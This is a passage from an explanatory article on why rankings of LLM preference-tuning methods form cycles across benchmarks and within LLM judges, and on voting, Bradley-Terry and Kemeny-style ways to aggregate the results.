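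Cycles can be rare even in a subject where one has been found. The team tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on every subject, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of the combinations. That share was 99% with accuracy metrics alone and 33% with time or length included.

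The 99% is less surprising given that the four accuracy metrics all check for the same answer and differ mainly in how strictly they treat extra text. Combining one accuracy metric with time and length is more like combining benchmarks that measure different things. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 81% of those cases, although only 40% were single-peaked. Most of the sets also contained only three to five models, and cycles are more likely in larger sets.

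On OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets had one of the three patterns, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other model, even though there was a cycle among the models below it. So checking for cycles directly is better than relying on one of the patterns.

Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the majority-vote ranking if it is consistent. If it isn't, they recommend looking for a method that beats every other one. If there is none, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and choosing within that group by what matters for the application. Among the nine methods on the Mistral-7B base model, SimPO beats every other method, and R-DPO does if SimPO is left out. The cycle affects only fourth to sixth place, so a team can ignore it when choosing one method but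 not when publishing a full ranking.

### Cycles within one judge

A single judge can also produce cycles, by preferring response A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for this on the AlpacaEval prompts, showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of prompts produced inconsistent preferences, depending on which three models they compared. The share was highest when all three models were about equally good, as models tuned from the same starting model often are.

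With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the share was 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so this judge was hardly more consistent than chance. On more than 96% of the prompts, its preference in at least one comparison depended on the order of the responses. Both judges are old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

The cycles on single prompts mostly canceled out in the totals. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates when the judge compared each pair in both orders, and a few when it compared each pair in only one random order.

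The win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If the win rates reflected a single scale of quality, GPT-4 Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Because of differences like this, rankings depend on the baseline. When the team used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. Between two baselines, an average of 61% kept their rank.

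AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 use different baselines, which could cause some of the swaps between their rankings. Nobody seems to have tested how many. A benchmark with a fixed baseline never shows a cycle, because it gives each method a single score and scores can always be ranked. Any inconsistency in the judge's preferences appears only when the baseline changes.

Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With length control, this raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.82 to 0.86. If no models tied, the number of pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190, a modest gain for much more judging. The extra judging is manageable for a paper on tuning methods, since nine methods need 36 comparisons per prompt instead of nine. For larger leaderboards, they suggest matching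 each new model with a few opponents of similar strength, which worked almost as well.

### Finding the true order

The best rule depends on why the benchmarks disagree. If they all measure the same quality with errors, the methods have a true order, and combining the benchmarks helps estimate it. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter (here, each benchmark) is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority of enough voters is almost certain to be right. For example, if three such benchmarks each order a pair of methods correctly 75% of the time, their majority is correct 84% of the time.

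Kemeny's rule also makes sense as an estimate. Suppose each benchmark orders each pair correctly with probability $p$, independently of everything else. For a proposed true order with $D$ swaps against the benchmarks, out of $N$ comparisons in total, the probability of the observed results is

$$p^{\,N-D}(1-p)^{D}$$

When $p$ is above one half, this probability is largest for the order with the fewest swaps, which is the order Kemeny's rule chooses. That order is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate.

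The assumption that $p$ is the same for every pair is weak, because a benchmark is much more likely to be right about a 10-point gap than about a 0.1-point gap. An estimate should therefore use the scores and their errors when they are available. If ORPO's true lead over SLiC-HF is the same on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, weighting the two observed gaps by their precision gives an estimated lead of 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.8. The same calculation puts ORPO 1.1 points ahead of IPO, and IPO about half a point ahead of SLiC-HF. These estimates resolve the cycle, but only ORPO's lead over SLiC-HF is larger than noise would normally produce.

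The assumption that errors are independent is an even bigger problem. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 share a judge, and all three benchmarks test the same checkpoints, so the judge's preferences or a lucky training run can skew several rankings in the same direction.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the benchmarks share a single verdict on some pairs and judge the rest independently. About 25% of pairs of baseline methods swap places between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table shows how accurate three such benchmarks could be, if any two of them disagree on 25% of pairs:

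| Pairs with a shared verdict | Accuracy of one benchmark | Accuracy of the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 94% |
| 25% | 79% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Three good benchmarks can have the same swap rate as three that do no better than chance. Shared errors make benchmarks agree more, so agreement alone can't show that they are right. Shared errors also limit how much adding benchmarks can help. In the middle row, even an unlimited number of similar benchmarks would leave the majority wrong on about 5% of pairs. A benchmark with a different judge, or a second training run of each method, would add more information than another set of prompts with the same judge.

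### Balancing different goals

If the benchmarks measure different skills, there may be no single true order. On the Mistral-7B base model, SimPO leads ORPO by 6.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, while ORPO leads SimPO by 20 points on the math test GSM8K. Testing on more prompts would measure both gaps more precisely, but which method is better overall would still depend on how much the user values chat relative to math.

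Majority voting is a poor way to make this choice, because the result depends on how many benchmarks cover each skill. SimPO would win a vote among two chat benchmarks and one math test, but ORPO would probably win if a second math test replaced one of the chat benchmarks. Explicit weights are clearer. In a weighted average, SimPO beats ORPO if a point on AlpacaEval 2 counts for more than about 2.9 points on GSM8K.

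Some methods can be ruled out without choosing weights. With GPT-4 as the judge, R-DPO beats both ORPO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and it beats SLiC-HF on two of them and ties on the third. Someone who cares only about these three benchmarks has no reason to choose any of the methods in the cycle. ORPO becomes a serious option again if math also matters.
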